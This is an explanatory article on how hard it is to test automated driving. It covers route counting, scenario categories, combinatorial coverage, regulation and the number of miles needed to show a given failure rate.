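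The savings increase with the size of the map. Minato and colleagues represented all 575,780,564 routes on the 6 by 6 grid in a diagram of 9,430 nodes, and their program took 0.04 seconds. The 7 by 7 grid needed 33,578 nodes, less than four times as many. But the diagrams eventually become too large. In Guttmann and Jensen's related method, storage grows roughly threefold with each extra block of width, which they identify as the main limit on the size of grid they can count.

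A program can also estimate the number of routes by sampling. Chehreghani describes a method by Roberts and Kroese in which a simulated car chooses at random among the unvisited neighbouring junctions until it reaches its destination or gets stuck. The estimate from each trip is the product of the numbers of choices the car had at the junctions along the way, or zero if it got stuck. On the five-junction network, a car that goes A–C–B–D–E has two choices at A, three at C and one each at B and D, so the estimate is 2 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 6. Other trips give 8, 12 or 0, and the average over many trips approaches the true number, seven.

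*International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (Inoue, Yasuda and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which programs counted the routes through 150 networks, many based on real communication systems. The organisers limited the length of the routes, partly because large detours often don't matter in practice. At least one program solved 139 of the problems within ten minutes, and the answers went up to 10^41 routes. The organisers had no independent source of correct answers for the hardest problems, because the only way to verify a count is to solve the problem again, so they accepted an answer as correct if several programs agreed on it.

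A tester may find a fair sample of reasonable routes more useful than a count of them. *Direct sampling of short paths for contiguous partitioning* (Pegden and Sevekari, 2023) proves that a program can draw such a sample in polynomial time if the routes are only slightly longer than the shortest. In one example, the routes are 700 blocks long and cross a 300 by 300 grid, where the shortest route is 600 blocks. The sample varies the streets a car takes but does not cover what happens on them.

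### Closures, hours and new streets

A real street network also changes from day to day. The 6 by 6 grid has 84 streets between neighbouring junctions. If each is either open or closed, there are 2^84 patterns of closures, or about 1.9 × 10^25. Most of these patterns close about half the streets. Only 98,855 have three or fewer streets closed, including the one with no closures. Counting routes is useful to planners because a road closure causes less disruption in a network with more alternative routes. *Quantitative evaluation of the national road network around Ishikawa Prefecture* (Kawagoe, 2023) uses the number of non-intersecting routes to assess a road network in Japan.

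The time of day also matters. *Analyzing Traffic Problem Model with Graph Theory Algorithms* (Tan, 2014) treats the delay on each street as a function of when the car reaches it, which depends on the delays before it. Combining 24 departure hours with the 98,855 closure patterns gives about 2.4 million cases for one start and destination. Dijkstra's algorithm can handle this kind of delay with small changes, as long as entering a street later never means leaving it earlier.

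Maps also become outdated. Adding a street from B to E in the small network increases the number of simple routes from seven to ten. Closing B–D in the original network leaves only four and raises the best time from 10 to 12 minutes. So a test result for the old map doesn't show that the planner has the right information about the new one.

Drivers also change routes during a trip. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) notes that considering every path between all starts and destinations in a city seems computationally impossible. Researchers who model drivers' choices therefore generate a smaller set of plausible routes, or use a sample and correct for the routes it leaves out.

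### Route, manoeuvre and motion

Engineers commonly divide a self-driving car's decisions into three levels. Route choice determines which streets to take. Manoeuvre choice determines what to do in traffic over the next few seconds, such as changing lane or giving way. Motion planning sets the exact path and speed, usually many times a second.

| Level | Decision at a left turn | Possible failure |
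|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Turn left at the next junction | The map does not show that left turns are forbidden |
| Manoeuvre choice | Wait for an oncoming cyclist or turn first | The car misjudges the cyclist's speed |
| Motion planning | Follow a particular curve at 4 metres per second | The car cuts the corner and hits the kerb |

The route counts concern only the first level, route planning, which is the easiest to test. A tester can compare the planner's route with one from a second program, and an error often only delays the trip. The other levels involve more choices and more dangerous errors. A motion planner that chose among three steering changes and three speed changes ten times a second would have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences for each second of driving, though most would be nearly identical or physically impossible.

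Testing each level separately reduces the number of cases but can miss failures that arise from how the levels interact. A late instruction to turn left may be harmless on an empty road but cause a dangerous lane change in heavy traffic. A car that uses a single neural network to convert camera images into steering and braking may have no separate levels to test.

### A minute of traffic

Suppose the car stays on one route and three other road users are nearby. Each has five possible manoeuvres: keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right. Together they have 5^3 = 125 combinations. If they choose again every second for a minute, there are 125^60 possible sequences, or about 10^126.

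This figure rests on invented assumptions, but it shows how little traffic is needed to exceed the counts for chess and Go. The number of sequences exceeds the number of legal chess positions after 22 seconds, Shannon's number of chess games after 58 seconds and the number of legal Go positions after 82 seconds. A fourth road user would increase the total for one minute to about 10^168. With three road users, a 20-minute trip would have about 10^2,516 sequences.

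The estimate leaves out the car's own actions, the weather, the road surface, and the exact positions and speeds of everyone involved. Twenty such parameters with ten values each give 10^20 combinations, and testing them all at one millisecond per test would take about 3 billion years.

Many of the sequences are physically impossible, such as those in which a cyclist on an ordinary street moves left 60 times in a row. Excluding them would probably reduce the total by a very large factor. Even fewer sequences are likely, since most road users keep going most of the time.

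### How finely to divide a continuous world

The assumed time step affects the total even more. Traffic has no natural units like the squares of a chessboard, so whoever does the counting decides how often a driver can choose a new manoeuvre.

| Time between choices | Sequences in one minute |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 1 second | 6.5 × 10^125 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.3 × 10^251 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 × 10^1,258 |

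All four rows describe the same minute on the same street. The 20-parameter estimate also depends on how many values each parameter can take. With two values per parameter the tests would take 17 minutes, with three values 40 days and with ten values 3 billion years. The choice of step size can therefore make driving look harder than Go or easier than chess. Route counts do not depend on a step size, since a junction is either on the route or not, but they measure the part of driving that matters least for safety.

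A tester can avoid the arbitrary step size by grouping situations in which the system does the same thing. Suppose a simple emergency brake is meant to operate whenever an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. There are infinitely many possible distances but only two behaviours. If the tester can read the program and see that it only compares the distance with 20 metres, a few tests on either side of that value are enough to check it.

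Now suppose that the brake has to work at all distances up to 100 metres, but relies on a neural network that fails to recognise pedestrians between 31.2 and 31.4 metres away. Tests at every whole metre would miss the failure, while tests every ten centimetres would find it. But the tester cannot know in advance that ten centimetres is fine enough, and another failure might be only a centimetre wide. If the tester chose distances at random, they would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of finding the 20-centimetre failure.

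Such a gap is harder to find when it depends on more parameters. If a failure occurs only when each of six parameters is within a particular tenth of its range, it occupies one millionth of the space, and a tester would need about 3 million random tests for the same 95% chance of finding it. If it depends on only two of the six, about 300 tests are enough, but the tester doesn't know which case applies.

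The difficulty of thorough testing therefore depends on how many situations the system treats differently. The step size a tester chooses doesn't affect this number. It could be far smaller than 10^126, which would make thorough testing feasible, but nobody knows it before testing begins. It can also change whenever developers retrain the network, even if roads and traffic stay the same. Testers who divide driving into scenario categories assume that the system behaves similarly throughout each one.

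## Choosing a finite set of test scenarios

Scenario-based testing divides traffic into a limited number of categories and runs some tests from each. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual order of work. Engineers derive the categories and the safety requirements, choose test cases, run them, and use the results in a wider argument that the vehicle is safe. The example below follows these steps for a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car.

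### Testing a cut-in, step by step

Engineers begin by limiting the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the car to drive itself. Suppose they list four road types, five kinds of weather and three lighting conditions, which makes 60 combinations. If the car drives itself only on motorways, by day, and in dry weather or light rain, two combinations remain. The restriction also removes junctions, oncoming traffic and nearly all pedestrians.

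Limiting the operational design domain (ODD) creates some new tests. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, for example, rain can still start while the car is on the motorway. The car then has to notice that it is leaving its ODD and either return control to the driver or stop safely. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the car actually meets. The car has to be safe in those conditions even when they fall outside its ODD.

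The next step is to name the scenario categories. De Gelder and colleagues use ten for German motorways, including a cut-in, a vehicle ahead that brakes, and a merge into an occupied lane. Experts can draw up such a list from traffic law and experience, or a program can extract it from recorded driving. Neurohr and colleagues point out that experts overlook things and that recordings contain only what happened where somebody was recording. They add that a complete set of categories does not by itself reduce the amount of testing. Engineers save work when they can justify leaving a category out.

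So far the cut-in is described only in words. The table below gives illustrative ranges for the logical scenario and illustrative values for the concrete ones.

| Parameter | Range | Values to test | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20 to 36 m/s | Every 4 m/s | 5 |
| How much slower the other vehicle is | 4 to 20 m/s | Every 4 m/s | 5 |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 5 to 50 m | Every 5 m | 10 |
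| Duration of its lane change | 2 to 6 s | 2, 4 and 6 s | 3 |
| Type of vehicle | Car, truck or motorcycle | All three | 3 |
| Light | Low sun or overcast | Both | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 4,500 combinations. In 180 of them, the automated car drives at 20 m/s and the other vehicle is 20 m/s slower, so the other vehicle would have to change lanes while standing still. Removing these impossible cases leaves 4,320 concrete scenarios. Running them on a test track at five minutes each would take 15 days of continuous testing for one category and one version of the software.

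Engineers can choose the values at equal steps or draw them at random according to how often they occur in traffic. Random draws make the tests more realistic but may miss rare but dangerous combinations. Other engineers focus on dangerous combinations, using an automated search to look for them in simulation.

Finally, the tester needs a pass/fail rule. Suppose the automated car is approaching the other vehicle at *v* m/s, starts to brake after *t* seconds, and then slows at *a* m/s². By the time the two speeds match, the gap has shrunk by *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres. If the initial gap was larger than that, the car could have avoided a collision. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a limit of this form for cut-ins, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s².

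| Speed difference | Smallest gap at which the car can avoid a collision | Tested gaps (of 10) at which it must do so |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2.7 m | 10 |
| 8 m/s | 8.1 m | 9 |
| 12 m/s | 16.2 m | 7 |
| 16 m/s | 26.9 m | 5 |
| 20 m/s | 40.3 m | 2 |

A collision is therefore a failure for 33 of the 50 pairs of speed difference and gap. For the other 17, the tester needs a different rule, because even a car that did everything possible would collide. The German research project PEGASUS proposed evaluating each test by whether the car kept a safe distance, whether it avoided a collision, whether it caused any collision that occurred, and whether it made the outcome less severe.

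The tester also has to combine thousands of results into one conclusion. A car that passes 4,319 of the 4,320 tests has a success rate of 99.98%, but the test it fails may represent a situation that occurs every day. Neurohr and colleagues consider a simple success rate adequate for comfort functions and doubtful for safety goals.

### Covering combinations with few tests

Testers often don't need to run every combination of parameter values. With t-way coverage, every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. The simplest useful case is 2-way coverage, or pairwise testing. Three parameters with two values each give eight possible tests, but four are enough to include every pair of values.

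| Test | Road | Light | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Low sun | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Overcast | Motorcycle |
| 3 | Wet | Low sun | Motorcycle |
| 4 | Wet | Overcast | Car |

If the car fails whenever it meets a motorcycle in low sun, test 3 will reveal the failure. But if it fails only when it meets a motorcycle on a wet road under an overcast sky, it will pass all four tests.

The reduction in tests is much larger when there are more parameters. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options that are each on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three options. Kuhn's slides extend the idea to a system with 34 on-off switches. Testing all 2^34 settings, or 17,179,869,184, would take 544 years at one per second. Covering every combination of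 settings for any three switches takes 33 tests, and for any four it takes 85.

So few tests can be enough because each one covers many combinations at once. There are 5,984 ways to choose three of the 34 switches, and each set of three has eight possible settings, so the tests must cover 47,872 combinations. A single test covers 5,984 of them, one for each choice of three switches. The 33 tests therefore cover 197,472 combinations, counting repeats, which is about four times the number required, although the tests must be chosen carefully to leave none out. A tester who set the switches at random would need about 100 tests for a 95% chance of covering every combination of three.

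According to Kuhn and colleagues, the number of tests needed for t-way coverage grows in proportion to v^t log n for n parameters with v values each. Adding values or increasing t therefore raises the number of tests much more than adding parameters does. Kuhn's slides give the example of a pizza order with 184,320 possibilities, where pairwise coverage takes 32 tests, 4-way coverage takes 570, and 6-way coverage takes 8,330.

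For the cut-in, 2-way coverage needs at least 10 × 5 = 50 tests, because the two parameters with the most values have ten and five. For 3-way coverage the minimum is 240, because each of the 24 possible pairs of speed and speed difference has to appear with all ten gaps. Both minimums are far below 4,320.

### What NIST found in failure reports

This method finds a failure only if the failure depends on no more than t parameters, so its usefulness depends on how many parameters real failures involve. NIST began to study this in 1999. Kuhn and colleagues report that 67% of the failures in a NASA database application each depended on a single parameter value. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and up to three for 98%. Other applications, including a browser, a server and medical devices, showed similar patterns, and no failure needed more than six parameters. According to NIST's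 *Our Research Program*, this finding is based on thousands of failure reports.

These results also show the weakness of pairwise testing, which many companies use because it is cheap. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. Higher coverage still costs less than exhaustive testing. In *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) claim that test suites 20 to 700 times smaller can detect nearly as many faults.

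NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes 4-way to 6-way testing as "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason" and acknowledges that nobody can guarantee finding every defect. The evidence for this claim consists of failures that people noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions at once would occur rarely and be hard to diagnose, so it would be less likely to appear in that evidence.

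Even if every failure involves only a few factors, the tester has to include those factors in the list of parameters. The cut-in parameters did not include a wet road, although the ODD allows light rain. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet surface, it needs 22.2 metres instead of 16.2 to avoid a vehicle that is 12 m/s slower. A car that passes the test at a gap of 20 metres on a dry track would crash in the rain, and even full coverage of the six listed parameters would not reveal this.

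The values chosen for each parameter also matter. If gaps are tested only at multiples of five metres, even complete 6-way coverage includes no test at 22 metres. The tests also need an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result for each test. Kuhn and colleagues note that 1,000 generated tests are of little help without one.

### Neural networks and sequences in time

NIST's failure data come from conventional software, where the pattern has a plausible explanation. A programmer's mistake usually sits in one branch of the code, which runs when a few conditions are true. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the faulty line runs only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. A neural network that recognises vehicles has no such branches, and nobody has established that its failures depend on six or fewer factors that a tester could name.

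Two experiments listed by NIST are encouraging. In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, 3-way tests of automated driving functions found every type of fault, but search-based and random testing did not always do so. In a 2022 study by Birkemeyer and colleagues, tests chosen for their combinations remained effective at finding mutants, which are versions of a program that researchers have deliberately given faults. Such faults may be simpler than those a network acquires in training.

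The failure of a car in autonomous mode to avoid a white truck involved a combination of four factors, so 3-way coverage would not have guaranteed a test of it. NIST recommends 5-way to 7-way coverage for autonomous systems. With 20 parameters of ten values each, 5-way coverage requires at least 100,000 tests and 7-way coverage at least 10 million. Engineers can run that many tests in simulators but not on a test track. Where generating the tests is impractical, a NIST tool can measure which combinations an existing set of tests or recordings contains and list the missing ones.

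Sequences in time are harder to handle. In the earlier example of a minute of traffic, three road users each chose among five manoeuvres every second, which gave 10^126 sequences. A tester can treat this as 180 parameters, one for each road user in each second, with five values each. About 2,700 random sequences would then have a 95% chance of including every combination of values for any three parameters, and a carefully constructed set could be smaller.

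That is a large reduction, but it gives little protection against dangers that build up over time. Suppose the automated car fails when the van ahead slows down for ten seconds in a row. That failure involves ten of the 180 parameters, and the chance that at least one of the 2,700 random sequences contains it is about 1.1%. A scenario category such as "approaching a slower vehicle" handles this better because it describes the ten seconds of slowing down with a single parameter.

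Testers can also cover the order of events, and Kuhn and colleagues devote a chapter to test sets that do this. If only the order of any two events matters, two tests are enough for any number of events, because the second can run through them in reverse. But these tests don't specify how much time passes between events, and when another car cuts in, a difference of half a second can determine whether there is a crash.

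### When is a list of categories complete?

Testers who rely on categories need to know whether they have missed any. Florian Hauer and colleagues proposed a way to check in their 2019 paper *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* Their method applies the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a series when each packet contains one random card.

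If a category makes up a share p of all scenarios, the probability that it does not appear in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 2.996, so a 95% chance of seeing the category at least once requires about 3/p samples. A category that accounts for one scenario in a thousand requires about 3,000 samples, and one that accounts for one in a million requires about 3 million.

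Hauer's method starts from the categories already on the list. The tester measures how often each one occurs, adds an invented category with a small share p, and reduces the other shares slightly so that the total stays at 100%. A computer then draws categories at random in these proportions until every category, including the invented one, has appeared, and repeats this many times. If 95% of the runs finish within 3,000 draws, a real data set of at least 3,000 scenarios passes the test for that value of p. The tester concludes that a real category with that share would probably have appeared in the data.

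In Hauer and colleagues' calculations for artificial data, the number of categories made almost no difference to the number of samples needed. With p at 0.001, 15 categories needed 2,991 samples and 45 needed 3,001, both very close to 3/p. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues got a different result with real traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They cut drone recordings of German motorways into three-second scenarios, each with a vehicle of interest and up to eight others around it. They then trained a neural network three times to sort 9,841 training samples into categories by similarity. The network had room for 64, 128 and 256 categories, and used 64, 128 and 253 of them.

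| Share of the invented category (p) | 3/p | Samples needed with 64 categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Doubling the number of categories from 64 to 128 raised the requirement in the first row almost eightfold. Roßberg and colleagues attribute the increase to the rare categories that a finer division creates. For a category that occurs once in 10,000 samples, the 3/p rule gives 30,000 samples, which is close to the requirement of 29,986. The rarest of the 128 categories may therefore have contained only one of the 9,841 training samples. The invented category in the last row is so rare that it determines the result almost alone.

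By this measure, the 9,841 samples were enough for 64 categories at p = 0.001 but far too few for 128. The same recordings can therefore be enough or too few, depending on how finely they are divided. The finer division made the scenarios within each category more alike, but it did not help the network predict whether a vehicle would change lanes. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

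They describe their figures as approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations, while their formula required trillions. They had also balanced the data so that changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. On a real motorway most vehicles stay in lane, so the share of each category would be different, and so would the number of samples required.

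The test also assumes independent samples. A thousand scenarios from one traffic jam contain much less variety than a thousand from different days. The 95% also applies to only one unknown category. If there were ten, each with a share of p, the chance of missing at least one after 3/p samples would be about 40%. Categories much rarer than p can go unseen, and they may be the most dangerous. Traffic also changes, so a list that was complete before electric scooters appeared became incomplete once they did.

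### Coverage of the ODD and of the data

A coverage percentage means little without the list it was calculated from. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish two meanings of coverage. They compare the collected scenarios with the ODD to find conditions that have no examples, and with the recordings to find events on the road that do not fit any category.

They tried both on the same drone recordings that Roßberg and colleagues later used. For the first comparison, they combined their ten categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "in front left lane", and found at least ten examples of every combination. That is 100% coverage, though of a list they had written themselves. For the second, they checked whether each moment in the recordings belonged to at least one scenario, and about 75% did. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list.

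Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the second figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would also raise it to 100% without adding useful information. They do not settle what level of coverage a safety assessment should require.

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) define scenario categories by their features, such as a junction, rain or a pedestrian crossing the road. With n independent features there are 2^n categories. Some features exclude or require others (a car cannot change lanes on a single-lane road), so the researchers arrange them in a tree to avoid counting impossible combinations. They simulated city traffic and analysed it from every vehicle's viewpoint, which gave them the equivalent of 1,104 hours of driving.

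This traffic covered 100% of the categories based on road layout alone, but only 26% of those based on all features together, and 3,702 categories never occurred. More driving of the same kind would have filled the gaps slowly. In one analysis, 15 of the 175 observed categories accounted for three-quarters of the traffic, and overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads. A tester would cover the missing situations faster by constructing them.

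*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of conflict types from a large US study of human drivers, so the list does not depend on the developer. The study distinguishes 95 types, including rear-end near-collisions and turns across another vehicle's path. People labelled some recordings of automated driving by conflict type, an AI model that interprets images learned to label more, and a smaller program learned to imitate that model with less computation. The resulting labels show which conflicts a fleet has rarely met. Errors in the model's labels can carry over to the smaller program, and having met a conflict does not mean that the car handled it well.

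### Dividing the system instead of the traffic

Functional decomposition reduces the number of tests by testing parts of the driving system separately. Low sun can keep a camera from detecting a motorcycle, but it doesn't affect how well the brakes work, so brake tests don't need to include it.

In the cut-in example, suppose that recognising the other vehicle depends only on the gap, the duration of the lane change, the type of vehicle and the light, which have 10 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Suppose also that planning and braking depend only on the two speeds, the gap and the duration, which have 24 × 10 × 3 = 720 combinations. Testing the two parts separately then takes 180 + 720 = 900 tests instead of 4,320.

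In an estimate for nine motorway scenarios, dividing the driving function into layers for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other vehicles will do, planning the manoeuvre and carrying it out gave a larger saving. For 3-way coverage, the number of tests fell from 6.8 million to about 50,000, a factor of roughly 130. For 10-way coverage, it fell from 6.7 × 10^14 to 3.1 × 10^13, a factor of about 20, but that is still far too many to run.

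The reduction came partly from leaving out irrelevant parameters and partly from using the same perception tests for several similar scenarios. Some of it depended on the assumption, unsupported by data, that a simpler part needs a lower degree of coverage. The authors also chose the parameters and step sizes themselves and did not try the method on an actual vehicle.

Results from testing parts separately count only if the tests' assumptions match. If the brake tests assume that the car recognises a cut-in within 0.35 seconds, the perception tests have to check that it does. A perception system that usually takes 0.7 seconds might pass a test that only checks whether it detects the motorcycle, and the brakes might pass their own tests. With a speed difference of 12 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, the complete car would still crash, because it would need 20.4 metres to slow to the motorcycle's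 speed. Some tests of the whole vehicle therefore remain necessary.

### Can one test speak for its class?

With all these methods, testers run a few concrete scenarios and draw conclusions about many others. According to Neurohr and colleagues, this assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the outcome. If that is true, passing a test at 20 metres is good evidence that the system would also pass at 20.5 metres.

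Physics supports the assumption for braking. If everything else stays the same, a car that stops in time with a gap of 20 metres should also do so with 25, because it has more room. One test close to the limit can then represent all the easier cases. But Neurohr and colleagues note that machine-learning algorithms can misclassify an object after minor changes in the input, so testers cannot simply assume smoothness for perception. For example, a larger gap may put the motorcycle in front of a bright sign, and the car may recognise it later than at 20 metres.

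Passing a single test is weak evidence unless the car performs similarly across all the scenarios in a category. If it fails in half of them, it will still pass a randomly chosen test half the time. Categories that people find natural may also be the wrong ones for a machine. A driver would group a plain white truck with one that has a picture of a road painted on its back, but a camera system might respond to them quite differently.

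Testers can partly check the assumption by recording how close each test came to failure. With a speed difference of 12 m/s, a car that reacts within 0.35 seconds should stop with 3.8 metres to spare at a gap of 20 metres and 8.8 metres to spare at 25. An additional test at 22.5 metres should leave about 6.3 metres. If it leaves only one metre, the car's behaviour changes somewhere between 20 and 25 metres, and the tester should divide the category further. This method finds broad irregularities but can easily miss one as narrow as the 20-centimetre failure in the earlier emergency-brake example.

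The assumption is therefore more reliable where engineers understand why the system behaves as it does than for the parts that learned their behaviour from data. It makes sense to test the learned parts more, even when the categories look simple.

### Why a driving test is enough for people

The practical test for a driving licence in Britain includes about 40 minutes on the road, and no candidate has to handle thousands of cut-ins. Demanding so much more from a machine may seem unfair or excessive.

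A short driving test is usually considered enough for a person because examiners can rely on abilities that human drivers share. A 17-year-old who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a green coat, knows that a child may follow a ball into the street, and can recognise a motorcycle in low sun. The candidate has spent years seeing, moving and predicting other people's behaviour, and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash. The examiner therefore checks only the skills specific to driving, while the developer of an automated car also has to demonstrate the abilities that the examiner takes for granted.

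The driving test is thus another case in which people judge a whole class from a few tests, but this judgement is much better supported because examiners have long experience of the class. They know roughly how people who pass the test go on to drive, including that new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, which is why some places restrict what novices may do. Nobody has comparable experience with a new automated system, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

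Passing an incompetent new driver by mistake endangers the people around one car, whereas a fault that testing misses in a company's software is present in every car that runs it.

The objection does show that requiring a machine to pass an exhaustive test would be unreasonable, since no human driver has ever passed one. Machines are in some ways easier to examine. A simulator can put the same software through a million cut-ins, and the results apply to every identical copy, while an examiner who passes one human candidate has learned nothing about the next. A short driving test could still be useful as a minimum, since a car that fails it is clearly not ready.

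### What the rules require

Regulators in Europe have built scenario tests into the approval of automated vehicles, and De Gelder and colleagues named the main documents in 2024. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its track tests include a cut-in, and the technical service running them chooses the exact values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one particular case. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in four kinds of use. It contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, along with principles for deriving more from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

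The third document, the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, is general guidance for approval. It combines scenario tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and with monitoring after the vehicle is in use. It uses several methods because each has limits. For example, a track test can cover only a few concrete scenarios, and a simulator may model the sensors inaccurately.

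UN negotiators aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, so manufacturers and testers should check which regulation applies to their vehicle before relying on a list of scenarios.

In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers have long certified for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. As of 2025, those standards contained no scenario tests for a complete automated driving system, although some states, including California, required permits for vehicles with such systems. The developer therefore largely decides which scenarios to test and when to stop.

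## What miles driven can and cannot show

No fleet will meet every possible sequence of traffic, but a tester who only wants to know how often a car fails on average can estimate this from a sample. The sample size needed depends on the failure rate, not on the number of possible situations.

Dijkstra's multiplier has 2^54 possible inputs. If a tester tries 3 million randomly chosen pairs of numbers and every answer is right, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one pair in a million gives a wrong answer. The same 3 million tests would support the same claim about a 64-bit multiplier with 2^128 inputs. The claim is weaker than Dijkstra wanted, since up to 18 billion of the 2^54 products could still be wrong, but a low failure rate is enough for many purposes.

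### From failure-free miles to a failure rate

Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in any one mile. Its chance of getting through a mile is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n independent miles is R^n. If R^n is 5%, a car that bad would probably have failed within n miles. A tester who sees no failure in n miles can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below F. For any confidence level C, the tester needs R^n = 1 − C, which gives

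n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence and a small F, this is about 3/F miles, the same rule as for unseen scenario categories.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement would fall to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rise to 422 million at 99%.

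Each death during the test raises the number of miles needed.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, so the tester has to see some failures to estimate the rate. If a fleet has x failures, chance typically moves that number by about √x, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate in each direction. For this to be 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the American death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take them 400 years.

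Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers. The last row below gives the distance if the fleet really is 20% better and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
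| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the fleet is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. If its death rate were only 5% lower, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. But a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that it is safer.

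Critics have objected to the assumption of a hundred cars. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone can know before allowing cars onto the roads in large numbers. Aviation regulators know in retrospect that most large airliners have been safe, but they have to judge whether a new type will be safe when they certify it. If Jones's fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, about 96 people would also die in its crashes over those 14 years.

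### What has to stay the same

The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) assumes in its model that testing is uniform across the operational design domain, and warns that favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions.

Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on dry roads and 20 in heavy rain. In a city where 1% of its miles are in heavy rain, it averages about 0.7 crashes per million miles. In a city where the share is 10%, the same car averages 2.45. A tester who knows both rates can calculate the second average before the car drives there, but one who knows only the first city's average cannot. Test miles without snow provide no direct evidence of how the car drives in snow.

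The car's software also has to stay the same for the miles to count together. But engineers who find a fault will fix it, and the new software is a slightly different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

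Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. Researchers have instead tried to model the changes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 51 months of tests by Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. They used data on when human drivers took over to fit reliability growth models, which estimate how a system improves as engineers remove faults. Such models usually assume that every fix works, or average out the ones that don't.

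Finally, failures have to be independent. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one storm could cause several of them to fail at once. If failures always came in groups of five, the groups would occur only a fifth as often as the failures, so a fleet would need five times as many failure-free miles, about 1.4 billion instead of 275 million. Deaths are not fully independent even for human drivers, since one crash can kill several people.

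### When the acceptable failure rate is very low

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

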